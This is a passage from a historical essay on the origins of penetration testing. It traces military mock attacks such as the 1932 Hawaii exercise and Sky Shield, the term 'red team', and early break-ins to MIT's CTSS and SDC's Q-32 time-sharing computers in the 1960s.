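# The history of penetration testing, from military mock attacks to the Ware Task Force and the tiger teams

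## What a penetration test is, and why shared computers needed one

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system. People working for the system's owner or sponsor try to defeat its security controls to find out whether it can be done and how. In computing, the practice goes back to the 1960s, when machines first began to serve many users at once. Its early history is largely American and military, partly because the US armed forces were the most important single customer for computers from the 1940s onward, as MacKenzie and Pottinger note in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997).

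The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven definitions of *penetration testing* in its glossary of security terms, drawn from different official documents. Most centre on an attempt to get round a system's security features, but they differ a good deal on what the testers know. In one, testers work from "all available documentation", including source code and design papers. In another, they imitate real attackers, often against live systems and data. A team that has read the source code is running a different test from one that starts with a telephone line, so their results do not mean the same thing.

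An example from Ware (1970), *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, the report of a US Defense Department task force, helps to distinguish penetration testing from ordinary testing and auditing. Suppose each file on a computer has a four-digit code. An engineer doing ordinary testing checks that the system works as it should, and finds that a file opens with the right code and stays shut with a wrong one. An auditor checks whether the staff have followed the rules, and finds that they have given every file a code. The system passes both checks, but a penetration tester notices that there are only 10,000 possible codes, and that a user who doesn't mind which file he opens can start with any number. Souppaya and Scarfone (2008), in a guide to security testing, likewise list finding vulnerabilities and verifying compliance with a policy as separate purposes.

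A criminal could try the same codes, but he would not have permission. Permission affects how the tester works as well as his legal position. He reports what he finds and typically works under limits that a criminal can ignore, so a penetration test is always an imitation of an attack and may be milder than a real one.

### One job at a time, in a locked room

Early computers mostly worked in batches. A user put a program on punched cards or paper tape, carried it to the computer centre and came back later for the printout. The machine usually finished one job before starting the next, and users could not interact with a program while it was running.

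Existing methods were enough to protect secrets in such a place. Ware's task force described the traditional principle as isolation, which meant putting the whole system where outsiders could hardly get in. Weissman called this the "sheltered" approach in a 1969 conference paper, *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*. It meant limiting who could enter the computer room and shielding the equipment, because electronic circuits give off radiation that an eavesdropper can pick up. The machine served one user at a time, so the staff could treat each run according to the secrecy of its data. After a secret job, they could erase any data left in the computer, remove the tapes and lock them away.

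Ware (1967), in *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, pointed out that even under this arrangement, a job might accidentally print parts of an earlier program from a partly re-used magnetic tape. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, such leaks caused little concern at the time.

### What time-sharing changed

Batch working was slow for programmers, who might wait several hours to learn of a single misplaced character in their code. A time-sharing system removed this wait by serving many users at once through terminals. The computer ran each user's program in turn for a brief slice of time, cycling through them so quickly that each person seemed to have the machine to himself. By 1963 the system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could serve 24 users at once, on teletypewriters connected through the institute's telephone system.

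Weissman identified the features of shared computers that made a locked room inadequate protection. Users with different access rights worked at the same time from outside the room, their programs shared the computer's memory, and the machine could access files of differing sensitivity at once. The locked door still kept strangers away from the equipment, but it did not protect against a user at a distant terminal, whose program was already in the computer's memory.

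James Anderson, a consultant, wrote the report of a study panel that the US Air Force had commissioned, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*. Anderson (1972) wrote that time-sharing replaced manual and easily visible controls with "logical and intangible program controls". A guard can see whether a cabinet is locked, but nobody can look at a very large program and see whether it will refuse every improper request.

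Anderson rejected the argument that a time-sharing system must already be secure because it has to protect its users from one another's mistakes in order to work. He wrote that the systems of his day gave limited protection against accidents and virtually none against a deliberate attempt. A faulty program goes wrong more or less at random, so a barrier that nearly always stops it is good enough. But an attacker searches for the one case in which the barrier fails and then uses that case every time, so someone on the owner's side has to look for it too.

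### How the machine keeps its users apart

An operating system is the program that controls a computer. Writers in the 1960s also called it the monitor, supervisor or executive. It loads users' programs, divides the processor's time among them, and manages the files and terminals. It must also keep each user's work separate, and it relies on the hardware to do this.

Before a user's program runs, the operating system sets limits on the area of memory it may use. On many machines, a circuit called a bounds register holds these limits, and the hardware stops any reference outside them. Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and communications-security agency, told a conference in 1967 that some machines then on sale blocked improper writing but not improper reading. A university could tolerate this because its main worry was one program overwriting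 another, but for an agency with secrets to keep, improper reading was the greater danger.

Memory bounds would be useless if a user's program could change them. So the processor has two modes, and it executes certain instructions, such as those that reset the bounds or operate the disks and tapes directly, only in privileged mode (also called master mode or supervisor state). Only the operating system should run in this mode. Users' programs run in user mode (or slave mode). When one needs a file, it calls the operating system, which accesses the file and then returns control to the program.

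Attackers concentrate on that hand-over. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the panel's shorter first volume, used the HIS 635, a Honeywell computer, as its example. The machine's bounds register kept a user's program inside its own memory, but most of the operating system, GCOS III, ran in supervisor state with the bounds check suspended. GCOS III and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. A mistake in the privileged code might let a user get the operating system to fetch data that his own program could not touch. With supervisory control, he could also replace parts of the operating system or target the file listing the authorised users, which often held their passwords.

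Passwords are a separate defence that connects the person at the terminal with an authorised user. Universities treated them casually. At Edinburgh, even in the late 1980s, each user had a four-letter password that could be an English word and never had to be changed. Four letters allow 456,976 combinations, of which only a small fraction are English words. In 1967 Ware had mentioned a stricter scheme, the one-time password, which is useless to anyone who copies it after use. But even the best password only establishes who is at the terminal, and does not stop a legitimate user from attacking the machine.

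### Two users with different clearances

The armed forces used rules they had written for paper documents to protect information on shared computers. Classification grades information by the damage its disclosure would do to the country. In 1970 the American grades were Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, with everything else unclassified. A clearance, granted after an investigation, makes a person eligible to read information up to a certain grade. Need-to-know is a finding that the person's duties require the particular information. A reader must have both, so a Top Secret clearance alone does not entitle an officer to read every Top Secret file.

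Weissman and his colleagues at the System Development Corporation, a contractor in California, turned these rules into tests that a computer could perform quickly. In their ADEPT-50 system, a job (a user's running programs) could open a file only if the job's level was at least as high as the file's, its compartments (special categories, such as nuclear secrets) included all of the file's, and its user was on the file's need-to-know list. The job's level was the lower of the user's and the terminal's, so an officer cleared for Top Secret who used a Secret terminal could open nothing above Secret.

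Two analysts might share one computer. Adams has a Secret clearance and plans supply flights. Baker has a Top Secret clearance and is assessing enemy radar along the same routes. Baker may read Adams's flight plans if her duties require it, but Adams may not read Baker's assessment. A computer that holds information some of its users may not see is called a multilevel system.

If the Air Force did not trust one machine to serve both Adams and Baker, it could buy a second, and Baker would have to carry the flight plans across by hand. It could let Adams work by day and Baker by night, and clear the machine in between. Or it could investigate Adams, and everyone else with a terminal, for Top Secret clearance. Anderson found all these practices in use and put their cost to the Air Force at about $100 million a year. The panel derived this rough figure from annual spending of about $347 million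 and an estimate that such measures raised the cost of an average system by around 40 per cent. Two Air Force commands told the panel that less than one per cent of the data in a planned system would be classified, yet they had to protect all of it. Even a terminal used only for unclassified work could end up in a vault with its own cipher equipment.

The forces badly wanted multilevel systems but had good reason to fear them. With both analysts on one machine, Adams can write programs that run next to Baker's data, and if he finds a flaw that gives him supervisory control, he can read her assessment and everything else. His clearance offers little assurance because, as Anderson observed, the authorities investigated people much less thoroughly for the lower clearances. An enemy might therefore place an agent at a lower level and let him use the computer to reach the rest. The panel called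 such a person a malicious user, a term it deliberately applied to both foreign agents and disgruntled employees. Certification is the formal judgement that a system's controls are good enough for a stated use. Weissman wrote that, as of 1969, no time-sharing system had obtained it for this kind of mixed use.

### Trap doors and Trojan horses

Adams does not need to discover a flaw himself if somebody has left him a trap door, a hidden entrance that bypasses the system's controls. Ware explained that programmers often make one during development so that they can change things easily, and intend to close it before the system goes into service. A disloyal programmer can also plant one deliberately. Sometimes a trap door arises by accident, when an unusual combination of settings opens a path around the safeguards.

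A planted trap door is hard to find by ordinary testing because it can lie idle until an accomplice types a particular string of characters. In 1972 Anderson's panel knew of no case in which anyone had maliciously planted one in the system software then in use, but it thought planting one was technically easy because computer centres installed manufacturers' updates without question.

A Trojan horse is a program that does something useful while secretly doing something its user would not allow. Suppose Adams writes a program for sorting lists, and Baker runs it. The program now has Baker's rights, so it can copy her Top Secret assessment into a file that Adams can open. It crosses no memory bound and reads only what Baker is allowed to read. ADEPT-50 had a partial remedy, which its builders called the high-water mark. The system recorded the highest classification that a job had touched and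 gave it to any new file the job created. A new copy of the assessment would therefore be marked Top Secret, but files that already existed kept their old labels.

### Four questions to ask of every case

A report that a team broke into a computer, or failed to, is of little use unless the reader also knows who the attackers were, what knowledge and access they had, what counted as success, and what followed from the result.

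Anderson doubted the value of penetration tests partly because the outcome depended heavily on the team's skill and experience.

What attackers start with matters at least as much. An outsider must first get past the password, but Adams already has an account. It may let him run any program he can write, or only choose from a fixed menu of queries. Ware's task force ranked systems as harder to protect the more programming they allowed. Attackers who also have the source code can look for mistakes in it before they touch the machine.

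Success in a penetration test can mean anything from crashing the system or reading one forbidden file to seizing supervisory control without anyone noticing. These outcomes differ so much that readers can't tell from the phrase "successful penetration" alone what the testers achieved.

If the result is a break-in, it proves that at least one way in exists, and the owner can close it, redesign the system or keep secrets off the machine. A failed attempt is harder to interpret. Anderson held that it gave no grounds for certification, because an undiscovered route might remain, so the state of the system's security was still unknown. That reading is severe, since a failure by able people with the source code must count for more than a failure by beginners, though how much more depends on the answers to the other three questions.

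## Mock attacks by armed forces: Pearl Harbor in 1932 and Cold War air defence

Armed forces had been attacking their own side's defences, on maps and in the field, for more than a century before anyone broke into a time-sharing computer. Histories of the practice often begin with the Prussian *Kriegsspiel*, or war game. Georg von Reisswitz, an artillery officer, published its rules in 1824, and the army took it up to train officers. Two sides moved red and blue blocks, which stood for troops, across a detailed map by giving orders to an umpire. The umpire placed on the map only the enemy troops that a side's own men could have seen, and settled each clash with tables and dice.

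A commander who reviews his own plan tends to imagine an enemy who behaves as the plan expects. In the war game he faced an opponent who was trying to beat him and whose troops he often couldn't see. But the umpire decided every result, and if his tables overrated a cannon, both players learned to overrate it too. Exercises with real ships and aircraft also gave commanders an opponent who was trying to win, but they still relied on umpires whose rulings could mislead both sides.

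### Carriers off Oahu, February 1932

Nearly ten years before Japanese carriers attacked Pearl Harbor, American carriers attacked it in an exercise. The Joint Board, which coordinated Army and Navy planning, issued the orders as *Grand Joint Exercise Number 4, to Be Held in Hawaii, 1932*. In the scenario, a hostile coalition called Black has captured Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, and Blue, the United States, has to retake it. The board wanted to find out whether an attack by air, sea and land would work, and whether Hawaii's defences could repel it.

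Each side got its own briefing. Blue's commanders read that about 18,000 troops held the island, with coast defences in good condition and probably no naval aircraft nearby. Black's commanders read that a Blue fleet with about 40,000 troops had left the West Coast on the morning of 1 February, probably to recapture Oahu. So the defenders knew that an attack was coming and could work out roughly when. They had also known about the exercise for months, because a U.S. Navy letter of May 1931, *Grand Joint Exercise No. 4 to be held in Hawaii, 1932* (1931), went to the commandant of the local naval district, among others.

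The ships and aircraft were real, and the orders forbade either side to invent extra planes, but most of Blue's army was imaginary. A boat flying a flag with the letter I in its bow stood for a battalion of infantry. Shane Reilly, in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, puts the actual invasion force at 640 men. Blue had four divisions of battleships, two aircraft carriers, cruisers and destroyers. Black had 20,000 men, 17 submarines and 45 aircraft, according to Time's contemporary news report, *Grand Joint Exercise No. 4*. An umpire sailed on every ship. If the senior umpires ruled a ship sunk, its crew hoisted a signal flag and left the battle.

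Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell commanded Blue's air force. His own account, the U.S. Navy's *Operations of the BLUE Air Force in Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* (1932), describes the attack almost minute by minute. He left California just after midnight on 1 February with the carriers *Saratoga* and *Lexington* and seven destroyers, to raid Oahu before the troops landed. From midnight on the 6th the ships ran without lights. At two the next morning, a Sunday, he fixed his position from two lighthouses, which the defenders might well have switched off in a real war. Between about 5.40 and 6.25 he launched 150 planes from forty miles off Oahu's northern tip, in a rough sea and a 35-knot wind. Because of safety rules, he was closer to the island than he would have been in wartime.

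The fighters attacked hangars at Wheeler Field and at Luke Field, which lay on an island inside Pearl Harbor. The bombers targeted the ammunition and chemical stores at Schofield Barracks, a large Army post. They met little opposition, and every plane returned to the carriers.

The Army had prepared for the attack, though. The eleven bombers that one squadron machine-gunned at Luke Field were decoys. The Army had scattered many of its real aircraft among smaller fields, where other squadrons found some of them. Fifteen planes dropped 45 heavy bombs on a depot from which the Army had already moved its ammunition.

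Submarines were waiting offshore too. A carrier had to steam slowly into the strong wind to launch or recover planes, which made it an easy target. At 7.25 the crew of the submarine S-42 signalled that they had fired two torpedoes at *Saratoga* from 2,500 yards, and an umpire ruled the carrier 19 per cent damaged. An hour later the same crew reported firing four torpedoes at *Lexington* from 1,800 yards, but an umpire ruled the carrier undamaged.

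### The argument over the umpires

The umpires counted 26 of Yarnell's planes as lost to enemy action in the first raid. He raided the island again on the 9th and 10th, and by that evening the chief umpire had cut his force to 52 aircraft. After the landings on the 12th he had 23 left. The umpires also assessed *Saratoga*'s damage at 70 per cent, including a bomb hit that closed her flight deck. In reality, the whole exercise put only two planes permanently out of service.

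Yarnell objected in his report that umpires often ruled in haste on poor information, under rules that worked in artificial or misleading ways. He also distinguished what an exercise demonstrates from what it leaves to opinion. His ships had actually crossed the ocean, and his pilots had taken off before dawn in bad weather and found their targets. But nobody had seen what the bombs would do, so he relied on experience from the First World War, target practice and weapons tests. On this basis he estimated that Blue would have controlled the air before the landing and still had both carriers.

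He was not a neutral judge of his own squadrons, but his complaint about the method holds even if he overestimated the damage they did. The umpires had no better evidence than he had, and because the attack was simulated, nobody could settle the dispute by inspecting the airfields.

### The popular story

Popular writers have turned the raid into a story about a prophet ignored by the battleship admirals. In American Heritage's *Early Warning*, the planes "bomb" ships at anchor and the Army headquarters at Fort Shafter, and the defenders protest that their battleships were at sea and would soon have caught the carriers. On the history website Images of Old Hawaiʻi, the planes go on to attack the ships along battleship row.

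The documents of 1932 don't support this. On 7 February, Yarnell listed each squadron's targets, which included no ships in the harbour. His planes bombed Fort Shafter three days later. The Joint Board had given all the battleships in the exercise to Blue, so Black had none for Yarnell to bomb and could not send any after him.

American Heritage also gives the defenders more than 100 planes, over twice Time's figure. It says the defenders persuaded the umpires to rule that 45 of Yarnell's planes were hit, whereas his own table lists 26 lost. It repeats a newspaper report that Black had not located the Blue fleet a day after the raid, but at least one submarine crew had found the carriers while the planes were still returning.

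Some of the objections attributed to the defenders are harder to check. RBM writes in *Fleet Problem Number 13*, a web article, that senior officers called an attack at dawn on a Sunday "inappropriate" and declared the defenders the winners. The article also places the raid in Fleet Problem XIII, a different exercise that the Navy held the following month, with the Blue fleet sailing east from Hawaii. Without a document from 1932 to support it, the Sunday complaint remains unverified.

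The popular version is furthest from the evidence on Yarnell's own opinion. American Heritage quotes the umpires' conclusion that carriers attacking Oahu against strong defending aircraft would risk serious damage and heavy losses. Yarnell came close to agreeing in his report. Although he had shown that a dawn raid could reach Pearl Harbor, he thought a real enemy was unlikely to try one. He thought it "hardly likely that this or any other nation will ever have sufficient carriers" to justify risking them against shore defences when other means were available. He wrote that a sensible enemy would use the neighbouring islands as air bases and keep its carriers out of range. Japan sent six carriers in December 1941.

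It is also unclear whether the Japanese learned the idea from him. American Heritage says that Japanese observers sent Tokyo a full report, and quotes a 1936 Japanese naval study that recommended opening a war with a surprise air attack if the American fleet was at Pearl Harbor. The quotation, if accurate, shows that Japanese officers had the idea by 1936, but not where they got it.

### What the forces changed afterwards

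Most of the changes Reilly describes concern how to attack an island. The guns, wagons and draught animals took more than seven and a half hours to land, because sailors had to push the guns down rails from borrowed motor launches while the mules and horses swam ashore. Major General Malin Craig, who commanded Blue's troops, wanted mechanised artillery that could roll off a landing craft. He also complained that the Marines ashore took orders from naval officers rather than him, and that his men had too little air cover. Reilly finds these concerns reflected in the Army's 1944 landing manual. Senior admirals concluded that they needed more carriers.

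The record is thinner for the defence of Oahu, but it shows that the danger was recognised both before and after 1932. According to Sunday Magazine's *Army and Navy Go to 'War' for Hawaii*, attackers in a 1925 exercise landed on the coast undetected by Army planes and marched well inland. The U.S. Army and Navy's *Joint estimate covering Joint Army and Navy air action* (1941), a planning paper that the air commanders in Hawaii drew up eight months before the Japanese attack, warned that a sudden raid on the ships and naval installations might prevent an American offensive in the western Pacific for a long time. It added that Japan, code-named Orange, had never declared war before attacking. The officers responsible for the island's air defence therefore knew of the danger in 1941, whether or not they had learned of it from the 1932 exercise. An exercise can reveal a weakness, but guarding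 against it requires funding and flying patrols through years in which nothing happens.

### Simulated raids in Santa Monica

After 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the US Air Force had to defend a continent against bombers. Crews in its radar control centres had to pick out a few hostile aircraft from heavy ordinary traffic and direct fighters to them within minutes. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica that worked mainly for the Air Force, set up a Systems Research Laboratory to study such crews. Three psychologists, John Kennedy, William Biel and Robert Chapman, ran it with Allen Newell, who had trained in mathematics and later became a pioneer of artificial intelligence.

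The researchers built a copy of a control centre and, between 1952 and 1954, ran four experiments in it, code-named Casey, Cowboy, Cobra and Cogwheel. College students crewed the first, and Air Force personnel crewed the others. The researchers fed the crew simulated radar pictures and telephone calls, with hostile aircraft hidden among the harmless ones. As the crew improved, the researchers increased the traffic. The crew members largely worked out their own ways of coping, such as learning which aircraft they could safely ignore. After a session, they went over their results together.

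The raids in Santa Monica followed a script, whereas Yarnell had chosen his own route, hour and targets and had changed his plans as the battle went on. The researchers could make the raids heavier, but their aim was to study how a team learns to handle a flood of information under stress, not to find a gap in the defence that a bomber might slip through. With a script, they could give a second crew exactly the same raid and compare the two crews. Nobody could do that off Oahu, where the weather and the submarines' movements could not be repeated exactly.

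The Air Force liked the results enough to want the same training for its working crews, so RAND took the method to the radar stations in what became the System Training Program. In 1955 RAND also agreed to help write the software for SAGE, the Air Force's computerised air-defence system. The two projects soon outgrew RAND, which moved them into a separate division. The division had up to 1,000 employees within a year, and in 1956 RAND spun it off as a non-profit company, the System Development Corporation (SDC). Weissman built ADEPT-50 at SDC, and the company's programmers were later among the first to break into time-sharing computers on behalf of the people who ran them.

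Engineers near Boston were meanwhile testing the Cape Cod System, an early version of SAGE. They began in September 1953 with only simulated data. In later tests, the Air Force sent B-47s to act as Soviet bombers, and interceptors took off from four bases to meet them.

### Sky Shield, 1960 to 1962

The largest of these tests were the three Sky Shield exercises, which NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, held across the whole continent in 1960, 1961 and 1962. American B-47 and B-52 bombers flew in from Canada and from over the oceans as if they were Soviet aircraft on a nuclear attack. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *This Is Only a Test*, the planners wanted to make sure that radar would detect the bombers, that fighter and missile squadrons would react, and that the United States could still strike back. Almost all civil aircraft in the two countries stayed on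 the ground.

The second exercise, in October 1961, lasted twelve hours. *Remembering Operation Sky Shield II, October 14-15, 1961*, a history page from the Air National Guard's 142nd Wing, lists some 1,800 fighters and 270 anti-aircraft missile batteries defending against 250 bombers. British Vulcan bombers also took part. According to *Operation Skyshield*, an online account, one set out from Bermuda and slipped past the American fighters while three others jammed their radar.

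The public heard little about how well the defence had performed. According to the same account, most of the results stayed secret until 1997, and some remained secret even then. Popular articles have since repeated the claim that nearly half of the bombers flying at low level escaped detection.

That figure covers only low-flying bombers, so it does not represent the whole force, and without the number of those flights, we cannot tell whether it is based on a handful or hundreds. It also measures only detection. A radar crew could detect a bomber and then lose it, or track it without getting a fighter there in time. If half the low-flying bombers escaped detection, the defence would therefore have stopped fewer than half of them, and perhaps far fewer. Even intercepting a bomber did not prove that the fighter's missile would have hit it, just as Yarnell's mock attack had not proved that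 his bombs would have hit their targets.

The conditions of the exercise could have biased the result in either direction. The defenders knew the date, and with the airliners on the ground they had fewer harmless aircraft to confuse with hostile ones, but American bomber crews probably knew more about the radar network than Soviet crews would have. Nobody can correct the figure for these effects without the full records. It does support the modest conclusion that the defence was seriously weak against low-level attack.

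As in 1932, the best-documented changes were on the attacking side. In *Operation Sky Shield*, Johnson (2025) found that the exercises exposed weaknesses in the tactics of the Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force. It still flew in high-altitude formations, a method from the Second World War that was vulnerable to air defences. After the exercises, the command switched to single bombers at low altitude, changed its jamming, altered its existing aircraft and cancelled designs for new high-altitude ones. Johnson's account suggests that the outcome depended heavily on height, so the figure for low-flying bombers does not show how the attackers fared overall.

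### The term "red team"

The planners of the mock attacks on Oahu and North America did without the phrase "red team". One side in the much older Prussian war game had red blocks, but red did not always mean the enemy. American planners between the world wars gave each foreign power a colour, with Orange for Japan and Red for Britain. The enemy in the 1932 Hawaii exercise was Black. During the Cold War, red became the natural colour for the Soviet Union, and players in American war games divided into Red and Blue teams.

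The earliest uses of "red team" that histories usually cite date from the early 1960s. In one, Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, had a red team and a blue team argue over which company should build a new military aircraft. In another, teams acted out the negotiation of an arms-control treaty. Neither exercise involved attacking a working defence. These are the earliest examples that writers have found in print, and officers may well have used the phrase in conversation before then. Computer specialists who broke into systems on assignment in the early 1970s were generally called "tiger teams", a term from aerospace engineering.

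### Does computer penetration testing descend from these exercises?

Writers on security often present penetration testing as a descendant of the military war game. The best support for this comes from the institutions involved. RAND's air-defence laboratory led to the training programme. That programme and the work on SAGE led to SDC, whose staff later attacked computers. Willis Ware, whose task force examined the security of shared computers, also worked at RAND. So some of the first people to think hard about computer break-ins worked for organisations with long experience of simulated attack.

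But SDC could have inherited the laboratory's contracts and buildings without inheriting its methods. By the time SDC's staff were breaking into computers, the firm was largely a software business. The laboratory's leaders had studied how teams learn, while the people who attacked time-sharing systems were programmers looking for mistakes in code. None of the four men who ran the laboratory is known to have taken part in the early break-ins. A memo or memoir in which one of the first computer testers named an air-defence exercise as his model would be much stronger evidence, but people who claim the descent usually don't cite one.

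The vocabulary doesn't settle it either. Air forces spoke of bombers penetrating a defence, and intelligence services spoke of agents penetrating an organisation. Early writers on computer security, who worried a great deal about spies, could have taken the word from either source or from ordinary English.

The remaining link between military mock attacks and penetration testing is their resemblance, which is real but easy to explain without assuming that one led to the other. Anyone who relies on a defence and can't wait for an enemy to test it may think of asking a friend to attack it first. This was especially easy with a shared computer, because every user already had a terminal and could start at once, without needing a fleet or closed airspace.

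A mock attack on a computer can also prove more than a mock air raid. Yarnell's pilots could show that they had reached the hangars, but an umpire had to decide whether they had destroyed them. If Adams, the officer with only a Secret clearance, gets hold of Baker's Top Secret assessment, he can print it and put it on her desk, so no umpire has to estimate whether the attack would have worked. Someone must still judge, as even Yarnell did wrongly, whether a real enemy would find the same way in or bother to look for it.

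## The first break-ins to time-sharing computers, 1962 to 1967

The earliest attackers of time-sharing systems were mostly the systems' own users, who wanted more computer time. Nobody had asked them to break in, so their attacks were not penetration tests. By June 1965, however, specialists meeting in California were asking for deliberate break-ins as a form of research, and in 1967 RAND and NSA staff discussed such attacks at a public conference.

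### A printout on a Friday night

Fernando Corbató and his colleagues built the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS) at MIT on an IBM computer modified to give the operating system its own bank of memory and a privileged mode. Richard Mills, who helped run the system, believed it was the first to identify users by name and password, though he had not researched the point.

His recollections appear in the IEEE Computer Society's *Compatible Time-Sharing System (1961-1973)* (2011), along with a confession by Allan Scherr. As a doctoral student, Scherr measured and simulated the system's performance. His simulations needed far more than the four or so hours of processor time he had each semester.

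Scherr had put measuring code into the operating system, so he had access to its program listings. He learned from them that the system loaded a user's running total of processor time into memory at the start of each turn and saved the new total at the end. He added an instruction to his measuring code that reset his total to zero. He could then use nearly four hours, reset the total and start again.

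This worked until a staff member, probably Robert Daley, told him that the system needed the space his code took up. The staff removed the code and withdrew his right to change the operating system. To get back in, Scherr set out to get the passwords, which the system kept in one file, UACCNT.SECRET, under the system programmers' account. Users could order a printout of a file by handing in a punched card with an account number and a file name. Late one Friday night Scherr handed in a card for the password file, and very early Saturday he took the printout from the system programmers' folder in the filing cabinet.

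Evidently nobody checked that a card naming the system programmers' account had come from a system programmer, so he didn't have to guess a password or get past the memory protection. But as an insider, he already knew the file's name and the account number, which a stranger would first have had to learn.

Scherr then spread the risk by offering the passwords to J. C. R. Licklider of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Defense Department agency that funded Project MAC, MIT's time-sharing laboratory. Licklider was interested in computer security and promised him immunity. Scherr later heard that Licklider had logged in as Robert Fano, the laboratory's director, and left taunting messages. Scherr also showed two other researchers, Donald Carroll and Peter Denning, how to get extra time.

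A printer in the machine room recorded every log-on, and one night Daley saw the name of someone he knew was not there. He traced the intrusion to altered code but couldn't work out what it was for, and Scherr didn't help him. Scherr heard afterwards that Fano had reprimanded Carroll. Scherr didn't confess until a 25th-anniversary gathering, where Fano assured him that he could keep his doctorate.

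Licklider gave Scherr immunity after the break-in, and it protected Scherr but did not help the people who ran the machine. If the two men had agreed on the attempt beforehand and told Daley how it had worked, it would have been a small penetration test. Instead, the staff kept using a printing service that could print out their passwords.

Scherr dated the printout to the spring of 1962, which is almost certainly too early. According to IEEE Computer Society's *Fernando Jose Corbató*, MIT replaced its earlier machine with an IBM 7090 that spring, but CTSS did not work on it until the autumn. Van Vleck (2025) writes in *The IBM 7094 and CTSS* that even limited service to users began only in May 1963. Denning arrived at MIT in 1964, and Scherr left in 1965. The printout therefore probably dates from 1963 or later. Scherr wrote his account in an e-mail in 2011, so long afterward that he could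 easily have misremembered the year even if he remembered the method correctly.

It may not have been the first break-in of any kind. Marvin Schaefer, a mathematician who later worked on American standards for secure computers, writes that Earl Boebert exploited a flaw at Stanford University in the early 1960s to read and alter a computer's memory and plant a Trojan horse. Schaefer mentions this only in a footnote and gives no exact date.

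### The password file as message of the day

The second well-known leak of passwords from CTSS was an accident. In *On Building Systems That Will Fail*, a lecture published in 1991, Corbató recalled an afternoon when anyone who logged in saw the entire password file instead of the usual message of the day.

CTSS originally let only one person at a time work in a given directory, or collection of files, so the text editor always gave its temporary file the same name. But about a dozen system programmers needed to work in the system's own directory, which held both the password file and the message of the day. They persuaded Corbató to make an exception and promised to be careful. When two of them used the editor there at the same time, their temporary files were swapped, and the passwords ended up in the message.

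Corbató remembered that this lasted 15 or 20 minutes, until a conscientious user telephoned the system administrator. The staff shut the system down and spent twelve hours changing everybody's password. Van Vleck, who had to change some of them, dates the accident to 1966, but he says that Bill Mathews, a user on another project, saw the passwords coming out and deliberately crashed the machine. Mathews entered an instruction that made the processor execute that same instruction endlessly, so only a manual reset could stop it. Van Vleck had already told this story in a 1988 note, now on the website Multicians. The two versions could both be true if one user telephoned while another crashed the machine.

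Members of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory already knew about such crashes. Mills recalled that they had quickly found the few operations that the system's clock could not interrupt and had occasionally used them to crash CTSS. For Mathews, a crash was the quickest way to protect other people's passwords.

Van Vleck traces the idea of one-way encryption of passwords to this accident. With this method, the computer stores each password only in a scrambled form that is hard to reverse, so a printed copy of the password file is much less useful to a thief. To check a password, the computer scrambles what the user types and compares the result with the stored form.

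The fault appeared only when two people used the editor at once in a directory where the old rule no longer applied, so testing with one user would not have revealed it. Corbató warned more generally that nobody can tell how private or secure a system is just by looking at it.

### A request for break-ins, June 1965

The System Development Corporation (SDC), which had grown out of RAND's air-defence training, also ran a time-sharing system with ARPA funding. The system ran on the AN/FSQ-32, or Q-32, computer in Santa Monica.

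In June 1965 SDC hosted one of the first large conferences on computer security. According to *US Government Computer Penetration Programs and the Implications for Cyberwar* (Hunt, 2012), someone there pointed out that an SDC employee had easily bypassed several safeguards the company had added to the Q-32. The participants asked for further studies, including some on "breaking security protection in the time-shared system".

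This is among the earliest known requests for people to test a shared computer's security by attacking it. Scherr had broken in because he needed computer time, whereas the researchers in Santa Monica wanted to learn about security. The account does not name the employee or explain his method, and it is unclear whether he had permission or which later studies, if any, began with this request.

Hunt argues that the Defense Department drove the development of sophisticated methods of computer penetration. The conference fits that argument, since SDC depended mainly on defence and other government contracts. The department's influence was less direct at MIT. The department paid for Project MAC, but Scherr attacked CTSS because his allowance of computer time was too small.

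### CANCER and the "state of war"

Schaefer writes in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the Q-32's safeguards were so easy to defeat because the computer had no privileged mode and no protected memory, so a user's program could do anything the operating system could. The staff could add rules in software, but any user who could write a program could change them.

Schaefer came to SDC from the mathematics department of the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1965 for a summer training course and stayed on. He and his fellow trainees soon ran into a shortage of space on the magnetic drums, which held programs until the processor could run them. To run a compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, a user needed an unbroken stretch of drum, but the free space was often scattered between other people's programs. Van Vleck saw the same problem when he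 visited in 1967. Users might have to keep repeating a command until there was room.

Schaefer and a couple of colleagues wrote a very small program called CANCER to solve this. It took control from the operating system, packed the other users' programs closer together on the drums and altered the system's tables to match. The group could then load its own program into the cleared space. CANCER had to finish within one 300-millisecond turn at the processor. Sometimes it didn't, and the whole system crashed.

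The crashes angered other users and the operating-system staff, but Schaefer recalls that the company dismissed the affair as "college kids having fun" and did not consider the trainees malicious users.

This was a reasonable judgement of the trainees. Schaefer knew of nobody who had used such tricks on the Q-32 to spy on other users' data or deliberately damage it. All SDC employees had defence clearances, guards signed visitors in, and the public could not dial in to the machine. But a program that could move other users' work around the drums could also read it. Someone with worse motives could have written such a program, and the computer had no mechanism for distinguishing that person from the trainees.

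The staff were less relaxed about users who interfered with the schedule. At first every program got 300 milliseconds in turn, which made interactive programs sluggish and compilations slow. Clark Weissman, who later built the ADEPT-50 system with its military access rules, divided the programs into two queues. Programs that regularly read from or printed to a terminal stayed in the interactive queue, and the rest went into the production queue, where they ran less often but for longer at a time. To stay in the interactive queue, users made their programs print a useless character every so often. Weissman's staff added more queues, and eventually a few users changed the scheduling rules while the system was running.

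The staff then introduced passwords, recorded activity on tape and wrote programs to watch particular users. The users wrote programs that stopped or replaced the watching programs. They could also access the system's audit files, which recorded who had done what, because no hardware prevented it. Schaefer describes a half-declared "state of war" in which each side responded to the other's latest measure. The contest was an unplanned and fairly thorough test of the Q-32, but fixing the main weakness it exposed required different hardware.

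Schaefer also remembers that nobody in his laboratory thought there was a computer security problem, which is odd because his employer hosted a conference on the subject the summer he arrived. As a trainee, he may not have heard about it, or the researchers may have thought that security mattered elsewhere and that the Q-32 was only a prototype. Either way, the people asking for studies of break-ins seem to have had little to do with the people breaking in.

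### RAND's missing studies

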